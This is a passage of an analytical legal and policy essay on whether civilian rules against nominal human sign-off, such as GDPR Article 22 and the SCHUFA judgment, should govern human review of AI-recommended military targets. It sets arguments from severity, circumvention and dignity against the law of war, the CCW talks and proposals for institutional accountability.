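Automated Decision Research's *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) compares national policies on civilian AI with what states had said about autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Automated Decision Research is the research team of Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. The team identified forty states with published AI policies, many of which acknowledge dangers such as bias, opacity and unclear responsibility.

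The group concludes that this recognition "should be taken as validation for parallel and related concerns" in the military sphere, and that new rules should start from the rights of the people affected. It also notes that states in the weapons talks mostly discussed explainability for the benefit of commanders and operators, whereas civilian rules such as Article 22 give rights to the person affected by the decision.

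The comparison makes it hard for these governments to deny the risks, but a government can consistently think AI is dangerous in both settings and want different rules for each. Automated Decision Research concedes that transparency, outside oversight and similar safeguards are harder to apply in the military, though it sees this as a reason for more concern about military systems, not for exempting them. It is also writing about autonomous weapons, not software that recommends targets to an officer.

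Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, does cover decision support, and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. Before lifting it, states would have to ensure, among other things, that life-and-death decisions are not "de facto automated". That phrase describes much the same problem as nominal sign-off.

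The briefing also states that a decision-maker needs training, information, time and procedures to exercise judgement. This is close to the civilian list of authority, competence, information and time. However, Human Rights Watch derives its list from the law of war, so an opponent could reply that there is no need to borrow from civilian law.

Advocates seldom set out their reasoning step by step, but most of it comes down to three arguments, from severity, circumvention and dignity.

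### The argument from severity

1. Refusing someone a loan affects them seriously enough to call for real human review.
2. The more serious the effect of a decision, the stronger the case for real review.
3. Killing someone affects them far more seriously than refusing them a loan.
4. A decision to kill therefore needs a review at least as real as the bank's.

The premise about loans overstates what the GDPR requires, because a bank that qualifies for an exception need only offer human review after the decision, on request. An opponent could cite this against requiring review before a strike, but the comparison is weak because a death, unlike a loan refusal, cannot be reversed by a later review.

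A stronger objection is that more serious effects do not call for more human review. The seriousness of killing is a reason to avoid mistakes, whoever or whatever makes them. If software misidentified fewer people than officers did, the same concern would favour relying on the software. Delay can also lead to deaths, for instance when a rocket crew is about to fire at a town.

Supporters can answer that nobody may know the software's error rate. Maya Brehm, who wrote Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), doubts that algorithms can capture the legal categories that decide who may be attacked. (Article 36 is a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, named after a treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, not the GDPR.) A program might detect that someone is carrying a firearm, but that would not make the person a lawful target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures and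 location. Deciding whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities requires a judgement about the circumstances.

A lender can later see whether the customers it accepted repaid, and so check the credit scores it used, but an armed force may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter. The claim that software makes fewer mistakes is therefore much harder to establish in targeting than in lending, and an army that cannot establish it has a weak case for skipping the review. Even so, the severity argument depends on reviewers catching errors, so it does not justify keeping a review that has been shown to catch none.

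### The argument from circumvention

1. A rule restricts the decisions that machines may make about people.
2. If a person's approval does not affect the outcome, the machine has in effect made the decision.
3. If such an approval took the decision outside the rule, anyone could avoid the rule by adding a signature.
4. The rule must therefore also cover decisions that have only nominal approval.

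European data protection authorities reason in this way when they refuse to count fabricated human involvement. The Court of Justice did the same when it rejected SCHUFA's claim that only its customers made the decisions. An intelligence unit that only "recommends" targets might make a similar claim.

An opponent of applying the civilian test to targeting would say that an officer's signature cannot evade a ban on automated decisions in war, because no such ban exists. No treaty specifically prohibits machines from deciding whom to attack. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reports that at least 129 countries support urgent negotiations on a treaty covering autonomous weapons. But the main forum for such talks works by consensus, and Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, think it is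 unlikely to agree on one.

The argument is more useful as advice to the drafters of such a treaty, who would have to define human intervention. Article 36 proposed one solution in 2021, which Privacy International quotes. It defined a category of "sensor-based targeting systems", including software that proposes targets to a human operator by matching sensor data with stored profiles. Such software stays in the category even if an officer approves its targets, unless a person has assessed the data.

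Accounts differ on whether approvals are nominal in practice. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by a system called Lavender, often checking only that the target was male. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants and says that its analysts examine each target independently.

Many systems probably fall between real assistance and real replacement. *When is a decision automated*, an article on public decisions about migration and asylum, argues that the legal definitions in the GDPR and the AI Act fail to capture systems that assist officials without entirely replacing them. An opponent could conclude from this that an officer who usually follows a good program is not evading anything. The article, however, proposes a finer classification of automated systems to supplement the existing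 protection.

The finding also counts against copying Article 22 word for word. In 2019 Hoofnagle and colleagues thought that systems which supplement human judgement appeared to escape the prohibition. They expected the article to be applied as little as its predecessor, which they called a "dead letter". The SCHUFA judgment has since made that prediction look too pessimistic, but a treaty that copied the word "solely" without the case law on nominal review would have the old weakness.

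Haste can make a review as meaningless as a token signature does. In 2025 British forces tested ASGARD, a prototype targeting network whose promoters said it could shorten targeting from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues that an armed force should not be able to excuse poor checks by citing time pressure created by its own choice of technology. European data protection guidance likewise does not accept a large caseload as an excuse for a hurried review. Human Rights Watch's argument is weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as in defence against incoming missiles.

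### The argument from dignity

1. Nobody may treat a person as a mere object of a calculation.
2. If software picks out a person for attack and nobody considers him as an individual, the attacker treats him as such an object.
3. Someone must therefore consider him as an individual before the attack.

The idea has civilian origins. Automated Decision Research quotes an EU expert group's guidelines, which contrast moral subjects with "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". It pairs them with a statement by ten states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, that weapons designed to target humans "boil life-and-death determinations down to data points".

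According to Human Rights Watch's 2025 report, respect for dignity depends on how an attacker comes to use force as well as on the result, so even an autonomous weapon that made no mistakes would violate it. The report quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, who wrote in 2013 that "a human being somewhere has to take the decision to initiate lethal force" and bear moral responsibility for it. Supporters can therefore argue for human review without claiming that people are more accurate than machines.

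Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may be more precise than those operated by people. They object because the law of war permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and they consider this freedom to hold back fundamental to human dignity. They also ask how far this reasoning extends to decision-support systems, where critics say that deferring to recommendations can leave people with only nominal control.

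On their view, a reviewer should do more than check whether a person falls into a lawful category. The reviewer should also be free to spare someone the law allows the force to attack, such as a fighter who is at home and poses no immediate threat. Similarly, under the civilian test, a loan officer with real authority can lend to an applicant despite a poor score.

An opponent would deny that an attacker must consider each person as an individual. An artillery crew may lawfully shell an enemy position without knowing who is in it. If that is compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why quickly approving a named target is not, since the officer knows more about the person than the crew does. Supporters can fairly reply that a commander judged the position worth attacking, whereas an officer who merely signs has left the equivalent judgement to a program. But on this reply, the officer's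 approval is wrong because the officer did not make that judgement, rather than because the officer did not consider the target as an individual.

The argument may also lead to a much stricter rule than the civilian one. Article 36 discusses "signature strikes", in which drones attack groups of men who show characteristics associated with terrorism, although the attackers do not know who they are. People intervened before and during every such strike, but critics still objected that the characteristics did not match the legal definition of a lawful target. If it is wrong to kill people because they fit a profile, it remains wrong when a person carefully reviews the decision.

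Article 36 accordingly wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and it quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as suggesting that concerns about dignity and human agency "perhaps" rule out such weapons. Article 22 is milder and lets a bank profile applicants as long as a person really decides. Anyone who justifies the civilian test by appealing to dignity therefore has to explain why real review is enough when the profile leads to a killing.

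### What supporters would borrow

In a later statement, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36 calls on states to stop using AI-driven systems as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. It says those rules should prevent such systems from serving as the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

This goes further than Article 22's "solely" and is closer to the "determining role" in the SCHUFA judgment. Even if an officer checked every nomination diligently, the software could still be the primary basis for the attacks if it alone had supplied the names. Better reviews might then not be enough to comply. The force might have to find its targets by other means and use the software only as a check, which would remove much of the reason for buying it.

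Article 36 also wants people to have a right to keep their personal data out of military targeting systems. This right is hardly workable against an enemy's intelligence service, because fighters would be the first to use it. It is more plausible against companies that hold data on civilians, and Article 36 does want companies to protect it. Privacy International's related proposal would not require individuals to act, because it asks states to ensure that nobody reuses civilian data, especially data from social media or commercial collection, for targeting without clear and lawful safeguards.

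Privacy International, however, has little confidence in the reviewer. It expects an operator to trust a complex system too readily and to have too little time to understand it, and it argues that control can never lie with one person. Its recommendations to states cover the data, the justification for processing them and independent oversight, but set no standard for human review.

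## The view that the law of war already sets the test

Opponents of borrowing from Article 22, few of whom defend nominal sign-off, argue that armed forces already have a legal test for attacks, which states wrote for war, and that a test made for lenders would suit war badly. Governments have argued this mostly in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

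### The reasonable commander

Lawyers usually judge an attack by asking whether a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, could have approved it. The idea goes back at least to 1948, when an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic for devastating northern Norway as his troops retreated. The Soviet pursuit he feared never came, so the destruction had served no purpose. The tribunal still acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to him.

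In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the standard more objectively, in a case about attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. It asked what harm a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available".

Under this standard, two competent commanders may disagree over how much risk to civilians destroying a bridge justifies, and both may be within the law. The standard also sets no minimum review time or number of reviewers. If the evidence on an officer's screen plainly shows a tank column in open desert, approving the strike in twenty seconds is lawful. Under Article 22, by contrast, a bank that lets software refuse a loan, when no exception applies, breaks the law even if the applicant would certainly have defaulted.

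Opponents can add that the law of war covers more than Article 22, which does not protect someone wronged by a careless human. The law of war applies equally to an officer who trusts a program and one who trusts a bad informant.

The law of war does take procedure into account, though. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz in Afghanistan. The strike killed dozens of civilians who had come to collect fuel. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation the next year, accepting that Klein had believed only insurgents were there. They examined how he had reached that belief, including the repeated phone calls to an informant at the scene.

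The duty of precaution explains why the calls mattered. It requires feasible checks, and what is feasible depends on the time, the danger and the means at hand. The opponents' better argument is therefore that the law of war has a procedural requirement that adjusts to circumstances. European data protection guidance makes much less allowance for a heavy caseload.

### Status and prediction

A credit score is a prediction about a person, but many attacks involve no such prediction. In a war between states, soldiers may attack members of the enemy's armed forces because of their status, even when they are asleep or retreating, unless they are surrendering, wounded or otherwise out of the fight. Nobody has to show that a particular soldier would have fired. (Human rights law is stricter about killing, but lawyers dispute how far it applies in combat.) On this view, these attacks do not raise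 the unfairness that Article 22 addresses, which is judging a person by data about similar people.

This argument is convincing for a uniformed army, but much less so for an armed group whose members wear ordinary clothes and live among civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people in such groups may be attacked on the basis of membership only if their continuing role is to fight. Software that looks for these fighters has to infer that role from phone contacts, movements and associates. The inference concerns the present, not the future, but it goes wrong in the same way as a credit score. A fighter's brother, or the man who bought his old phone, may fit the pattern as well as the fighter does.

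Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A decision support system's score is partly a measure of doubt, so someone has to decide how much doubt is enough for the rule to apply.

The distinction would not take a decision outside the civilian rule either, because Article 22 covers more than predictions. If a program stopped a woman's benefits because it wrongly concluded from travel records that she had moved abroad, the error would be about her status, and she could still rely on the article.

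### The cost of not acting

A bank that delays a decision for a week keeps the applicant waiting and loses a little interest, but a commander who waits may lose soldiers or leave a town under fire. Opponents say that the civilian rule can require review because it treats delay as nearly harmless, and that a rule for war has to take into account the people a missed attack would have saved.

The argument is strongest against applying a review standard with no time limit to urgent targets. If a launcher is about to fire and a reviewer has thirty seconds, the reviewer can check only so much, and it would be perverse to treat the attack as unlawful for that reason. The argument is much weaker when a staff works through a list of several thousand names over weeks. Some of those people might escape while an officer reads their files, and a few might go on to kill, but someone in the force has to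 weigh that chance of future harm against the chance that the name is wrong.

The duty of precaution already allows for urgency, so the risks of waiting justify adjusting the review to each case, but not a routine in which every case gets the same few seconds.

### People make mistakes too

Opponents also object to comparing software with an ideal officer, because real officers make mistakes. Two American strikes hit the wrong targets, and no recommendation program is known to have picked either one. In October 2015 an aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, killing 42 people, after its crew mistook the hospital for another building. In August 2021 analysts followed an aid worker's car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

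The Kabul strike is a problem for supporters of the civilian test. The people involved had roughly what the test requires of a reviewer, including authority, training, live video and most of a working day, and they still mistook an aid worker for a bomber. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures.

Two disasters do not give an error rate for human targeting. The comparison is also slightly off, because an officer approves the strike in either case. It should be between an officer who gets names from analysts and one who gets them from a program. Software can produce far more names, and one bad setting repeats the same mistake across the whole list. The experiments on reviewers bear on whether the officer would notice.

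### Time, records and a lasting relationship

Data protection law is written for organisations that have a person's file, know her address and will still be dealing with her next year. She can ask why she was refused, send in a missing payslip and apply again. An army has no such relationship with the people it is trying to kill, and telling a suspect he was on a target list would only help him hide.

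This is a good reason not to copy the safeguards in Article 22(3), which depend on contact with the person. It has little bearing on the test for nominal sign-off, which concerns what the reviewer does. As for records, a program that nominates targets can easily log when an officer opened a nomination, what he looked at and when he approved it. An army that uses such software may have better records of its decisions than one that works by radio and telephone.

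### What the military instruments require

The best-known national rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires those who authorise or operate them to act with appropriate care and within the law of war. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

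The judgement requirement applies to a system's design, so a system complies if it gives an officer the opportunity to judge. A separate rule has to deal with an officer who does not use that opportunity. The civilian test, by contrast, depends on whether the reviewer used it.

The directive covers some decision support, because its semi-autonomous category includes weapons that find possible targets and show them to an operator who makes the selection. A separate program that sends a list of names to a headquarters is probably not a weapon system, and so falls outside the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours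 a smaller change, tightening definitions that people often confuse.

The directive's wording may already have changed. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. A week after the order, the US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how he would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up deployment, shortens testing or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

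The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The elements describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". This description seems to exclude software that only recommends targets, as does the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

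Some decision support software may also fall under the group's description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The legal scholar Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the description depends on a system's capabilities. Read literally, it could include an analysis program merely because the program can feed targets to an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair said before the text was adopted that the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A network that could fire unaided would therefore seem to be covered even if an officer approved every shot. Article 22 depends instead on whether staff really review the output.

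The experts' text calls for control and human judgement, but governments disagree about whether this adds anything to existing international humanitarian law (IHL). Türkiye stated its understanding that these references set no legal standard beyond existing IHL. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The ICRC wants prohibitions that go further than IHL, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

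The ICRC also failed to keep requirements in the text that matter for a review after the event. In August, its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep requirements that systems be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The final version no longer mentions any of these, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Traceability would have helped an investigator find out why a system chose a target.

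The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, and the experts are to recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold (2026), who works for the advocacy group Lex International, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding instrument was still possible (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The mandate concerns lethal autonomous weapons, so software that leaves the decision to an officer may get no rules of its own even if the process succeeds.

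This outcome gives governments that oppose new rules most of what they wanted, but it is little evidence of whether they are right. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, and a single state can block negotiations under the CCW's consensus rule. The result does favour the opponents' case on one point, because the law of war already covers an officer who approves a program's nomination, and a new instrument may not.

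### Whether a nominal approval leaves anything to judge

Supporters of the civilian test can reply that a standard for reasonable commanders assumes the commander weighed the facts. If an officer approved a name without reading anything, a court has no reasoning to assess.

The reply fails if taken literally, because a court can ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the file without inquiring into the officer's thoughts. The strike on the tank column is lawful even if the officer who approved it was not thinking about it.

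The reasonable-commander standard was developed for people who knew roughly what their information was, and it does not settle what counts as the information available to an officer using a program. Suppose that the program holds intercepts, locations and images about a man, and the officer sees only his name and a score. If everything in the program counts, evidence that the officer never opened can justify his approval. If only the name and score count, a reasonable commander could perhaps order a killing on those alone if he had good evidence of how often such scores are wrong among people like this one, but without that evidence he would be relying on the machine's reputation.

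Courts give commanders wide latitude because someone on the spot had to make a hard judgement under pressure, and judges with hindsight should be slow to replace it with their own. Rendulic benefited from this latitude because he had made such a judgement. An armed force that cannot show that anybody made one has a weak claim to the same treatment. The claim is especially weak on proportionality, where someone has to weigh expected civilian deaths against military gain, which a program that identifies a fighter does not do.

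The duty to verify is the strongest support for this view, because it binds the people who plan and decide on attacks. An officer who had an hour to check a target and spent twenty seconds has probably not done everything feasible, even if the target turns out to be lawful. On this point the law of war already prohibits much of the conduct that fails the civilian test, so there is no need to borrow from civilian law. Enforcement is weaker, because the statute of the International Criminal Court does not list a failure to verify as a war crime in itself, and few courts ever examine such a failure.

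The law of war mostly lacks a way to judge a routine. It looks at one attack at a time, and each of a thousand hasty approvals may be defensible alone. Portugal's data protection authority, by contrast, could object to a university's exam software based on how the review was designed. The nearest military equivalent is Article 36 of Protocol I, which requires states to review new weapons before using them. Sari thinks the UN experts' wording could extend such reviews to software that only feeds into the targeting process, but it is unclear whether the states that agreed to that wording meant this.

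## The view that accountability should fall on institutions

Some public lawyers would deal with routine hasty approval by placing duties on the organisation where it happens. They would borrow the civilian rules that require government agencies automating their decisions to test the software, keep records, give reasons and accept outside checks. They rely less on individual rights like the one in Article 22.

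### How programmers become rule-makers

The theory comes mostly from American administrative law. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron studied the software US agencies used to run welfare benefits, child support and the "No Fly" list of people barred from aircraft.

When an American agency decides something about one person, such as whether to stop her benefits, due process (the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure) entitles her to notice and a chance to answer. When the agency makes a general rule, nobody gets a personal hearing, but it normally has to publish its proposal and let the public comment.

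Citron argued that automation merges making rules with deciding individual cases, without the safeguards of either. Programmers who translate rules into code often change them, and in one Colorado benefits system they changed more than nine hundred. She gives the example of a woman of sixty who loses her flat, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law would treat her as homeless, which could increase her food stamps, but the system does not. It also makes the caseworker enter whether she is a "beggar", which no federal or state policy required. The woman cannot find out whether the caseworker entered a fact wrongly or a programmer wrote a wrong rule, so it is unclear which safeguards she is owed.

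A hearing may not help a person who challenges an automated decision, because the hearing officer may trust the computer. Courts disqualify hearing officers for personal connections to a party, but not for trusting a computer too much.

The same merger can happen in targeting. An engineer who sets the score at which a name reaches an officer has in effect made a rule about whom the army may suspect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of 100,000 men are fighters, and that at the chosen threshold the program flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 fighters and 990 other men, so more than half the names would be wrong. An officer who reads one file at a time cannot see that error rate, however carefully she reads.

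### What Citron would require

Citron wanted automated systems to keep audit trails, which record the facts and rules behind each step of a decision and who entered the facts. In targeting, an audit trail would show which intercepts and which threshold put a man on the target list.

She also wanted agencies to teach hearing officers about automation bias and make them explain in detail how far they had relied on the program. She cited studies in which people with such training examined a program's suggestions more critically.

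Agencies would have to test the software before launch, while introducing it and whenever policy changed. Independent experts would write the test cases, including unusual ones, with the right answers worked out in advance. The contractors in Colorado and Texas had not tested their benefits systems adequately. A military test could include a case like that of a doctor who treats fighters, or a man who bought a fighter's old phone. Such a test would be harder to build than a civilian one, because an army often does not know the right answer even afterwards.

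Her remaining proposals depend on openness. Agencies would publish their source code and set up boards where the public could comment on a system's design. Citron accepted that public safety might justify keeping the "No Fly" code secret. An army has a stronger reason for secrecy, since enemy fighters would study the code to avoid detection.

Citron also thought that agencies should not automate decisions that apply a standard rather than a rule. A speed limit of fifty miles an hour is a rule, which software can apply. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which calls for judgement in each case. The law of war's ban on excessive harm to civilians is also a standard, so an army that followed her advice would need a person to judge whether the harm would be excessive, however well its software performed in tests.

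### The balancing test

American courts decide how much procedure an agency owes someone with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge argued that the government should have given him a hearing before it stopped his disability payments. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, and told courts to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and the probable value of any added safeguard;
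3. the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

Citron cites Judge Richard Posner's economic reading of the test, in which the aim is to minimise the combined cost of mistakes and procedure. On this reading, a safeguard is worth having if it costs less than the harm of a mistake multiplied by how much the safeguard reduces the chance of one.

The result of the test depends on the safeguard. For example, a program might nominate a man because of his phone contacts, and the army might have several days to decide.

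The first factor, the private interest at stake, favours more procedure before the strike, because the person targeted could lose his life, whereas Eldridge could recover missed payments if he won a later hearing.

The result under the second factor depends on which safeguard is considered. The man knows better than anyone whether he is a fighter, but a real fighter would deny being one, so a hearing might settle little. An analyst who has not seen the score and works from a different source, such as drone footage, might discover that someone else now has the phone.

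The third factor weighs heavily against a hearing, which would warn him. It weighs much less against a second analyst, a log or a later investigation. On balance, the test supports a good deal of internal checking but not a hearing. If the man were instead about to fire a rocket, the third factor would rule out most checks on his file. Checks that the army had already made on the software would cause no delay.

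American judges have argued about this use of the test. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), four justices applied it to an American whom the military held as an enemy combatant. They concluded that the government must tell him the factual basis for his detention and give him a fair chance to rebut it, though they did not require this for initial captures on the battlefield. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the same reasoning seemed to require the government to notify people before bombing them. His objection is a good argument against requiring notice, but it does not apply to the other safeguards.

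How much the test demands also depends on who applies it. In a white paper leaked in 2013 and cited by Pearlstein (2013) in *Due Process in Targeted Killing*, the Justice Department itself did the balancing for the killing of an American who was a senior al-Qaeda leader. It concluded that a decision by an informed, high-level official could be enough. The Constitution may not apply to foreigners abroad, although Pearlstein notes that the Supreme Court held in 2008 that it sometimes can. An army outside the United States could still use the test to think about safeguards.

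Citron thought that courts applying the test miscount costs when a computer makes the decisions. Each hearing for a suspended schoolchild costs money. Hiring an expert to find a fault in a program is expensive, but it is paid for once, and the correction benefits every later case at almost no cost. A court that looks at one case counts the whole cost of the expert but only a tiny part of the benefit.

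Her correction matters greatly in targeting. A software audit that took 2,000 staff hours would be excessive as a safeguard for one nomination, but spread over 10,000 nominations it would take twelve minutes each. The time saved is smaller in war than in welfare, though, because fighters change their behaviour and the army would have to repeat the audit.

### Proposals for targeting

In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), Ashley Deeks compared the programs that American courts and police use to predict crime with those that armed forces might use to decide whom to detain or attack. She assumed that people would make the final decisions. Her main concern was a "double black box", in which military operations that are already secret and hard to challenge also rely on algorithms that are hard to explain.

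Several of the problems Deeks describes arise long before an officer sees a name. In Iraq, soldiers trying to survive roadside bombs gave low priority to recording data about them. Bombs that exploded also left less information than duds, so the US government knew most about the least effective ones. A program that treated carrying a weapon as a sign of danger would mislead its users in Afghanistan or Yemen, where many men carry one. Deeks also reports that the US military took a missile-defence program written for the upper atmosphere, where every target could be assumed hostile, and used it at lower altitudes, which led to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft. Better review of individual cases would probably not fix any of these problems.

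Deeks proposed "strategic transparency", under which the military would publish its reasons for using predictive algorithms, the law it applies, and how it tests data and trains users to resist automation bias. It would keep the algorithms and particular operations secret. She based this on the Obama administration's 2013 policy on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, which went beyond international law by requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatant would be hurt.

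She argued that having to give reasons improves decisions because it lets other departments, allies and computer scientists contribute. She also told the military that courts tend to defer more to a government with clear and regular procedures. This may persuade generals, but it is also a concern, because an armed force could publish good procedures and then face less scrutiny of whether it followed them.

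In *Coding the Law of Armed Conflict*, Deeks (2020) later suggested that writing the law of war into algorithms may change how government agencies agree on what its rules mean. This resembles Citron's point about programmers. Someone would have to settle in advance some questions that lawyers now leave to a commander, and the outcome would depend on whether lawyers or a contractor's engineers did so.

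Gregory McNeal, a law professor at Pepperdine University, studied the procedures behind American targeted killings. He distinguishes legal, political, bureaucratic and professional accountability, so a lawsuit is only one of several possible controls. His account in Lawfare's *How to Make A Kill-List* describes an elaborate process in which officials verify intelligence before adding a name to the list. Lawfare's *The Politics of Accountability for Targeted Killings* mentions an extensive paper and electronic trail of approvals and intelligence.

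If such records exist, an army could hardly claim that record-keeping is impossible in war. But officials built this process for names that analysts had assembled with some effort. If software produced names faster than officials could verify them, they would have to slow the software down or weaken the vetting.

### The Israeli judgment of 2006

Israel's Supreme Court imposed duties of this kind in December 2006, in a case two human rights groups brought against the policy of killing suspected members of armed groups. The Court rejected the petition but refused to approve the policy as a whole. The government had argued that "terrorists" were unlawful combatants whom it could attack at any time. According to the International Commission of Jurists' *Israel High Court rules on targeted killings of terrorist suspects*, the Court held that they remain civilians, whom the army may target only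 while they take a direct part in hostilities.

The Court set four conditions:

1. The army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activities. It bears a heavy burden of proof, and must check further if in doubt.
2. It must not attack if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest.
3. After the attack, there must be a thorough and independent investigation of whether the army identified the right person, and of the circumstances.
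4. The expected harm to other civilians must be proportionate to the military advantage.

Jewish Virtual Library's *Israeli Supreme Court Approves Restricted Targeted Killings* adds that the state might in some cases have to consider compensating innocent civilians. In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Government*, Barak, Rivlin and Beinisch made the investigations' findings subject to the Court's scrutiny.

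The Court placed these duties on the state and did not require it to warn the suspect or hear from him. The judges' first condition would apply to a program's nomination as much as to an informant's tip, although they were not considering software. An officer who had only a name and a score could not call the information thoroughly verified unless someone else had checked it.

Experience with the third condition has been mixed. In July 2002 an Israeli aircraft dropped a one-tonne bomb on a house in Gaza to kill the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh, and also killed at least 13 civilians. A commission that Israel appointed in 2008 reported in 2011 that the harm to civilians was disproportionate. It blamed failures in collecting intelligence and passing it between agencies, but found no grounds to suspect a crime. This partly supports the institutional view, because the fault lay largely between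 organisations, where a more careful final approver might not have caught it. But the report came more than eight years after the strike, and two of the three commissioners were former senior members of the army and the security service.

### Secrecy, deference and self-inspection

American administrative law does not itself extend these duties to targeting. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 exempts military functions from public rule-making and excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war" from its provisions on judicial review. Deeks notes that the law of armed conflict has no equivalent to the requirement that civilian agencies explain their decisions. Applying the duties to targeting would therefore require new legislation or policies that the executive adopts voluntarily.

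Voluntary policies are easy to withdraw. In 2016 President Obama ordered officials to publish yearly figures on civilian deaths from strikes outside active war zones, and President Trump revoked that requirement in 2019. *Targeted Killing and Credibility Signaling* finds that scholars agree on the need for legal restraints that another branch of government imposes or monitors, but argues that they have neglected the limits presidents set for themselves.

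Secrecy can also keep outsiders from learning that a duty applied. In December 2009 a US cruise missile killed 41 members of two families in a Yemeni village, according to Kebriaei's *The Distance Between Principle and Practice*. A Yemeni parliamentary committee found errors in the coordinates. The United States at first refused to comment, while Yemeni authorities claimed responsibility. American courts usually defer to the executive on national security and have dismissed suits over targeting without ruling on the merits.

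That leaves internal review, which in the United States often means an inspector general, an official who audits and investigates their own department. The Air Force's inspector general investigated the 2021 drone strike on an aid worker in Kabul. He found mistakes, confirmation bias and poor communication, but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Some of his recommendations were institutional, such as having someone present during a strike to question the team's conclusions. The military had at first defended the strike and acknowledged the mistake only after journalists cast doubt on its account.

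*The CIA and Targeted Killings Beyond Borders* (Alston, 2011) reached a harsher conclusion about the CIA: its internal controls, including its inspector general, had no discernible effect on its killings. Inspectors general also depend on the people they investigate. The defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing some matters on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's.

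Deeks concedes that outsiders may be unable to check whether the military trained a program on biased data, and that perhaps only the military and some White House officials could. According to Lawfare's summary of an interview about her later work, she now sees the double black box as a challenge to Congress, the courts and checks inside the executive.

Supporters can reply that secrecy weakens an individual right even more, because people cannot enforce a right against a decision they do not know about. An outside body can work in secret. Citron discusses a proposal for an independent board with security clearance that would examine how often the "No Fly" program flagged the wrong people and missed the right ones. A similar board for targeting could study a program's results over months without delaying any strike. It could also have the power to suspend the program, making it harder to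 ignore than an inspector who can only report.

Another possibility is outside review of individual names, which former attorney general Alberto Gonzales proposed for decisions to put US citizens on a kill list (Vladeck, 2014). This is realistic for a few names a year, but hardly for thousands.

A board that studies results would measure the program's errors, which the civilian test does not do. But, unlike the civilian test, it might excuse officers who signed every nomination without reading it, as long as the program's error rate was low. Some supporters of the institutional view could accept that, since the institution would have done its work. Citron could not easily accept it where the decision involves weighing civilian deaths, because she would not let software apply a standard.

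## The view that human review gives false assurance

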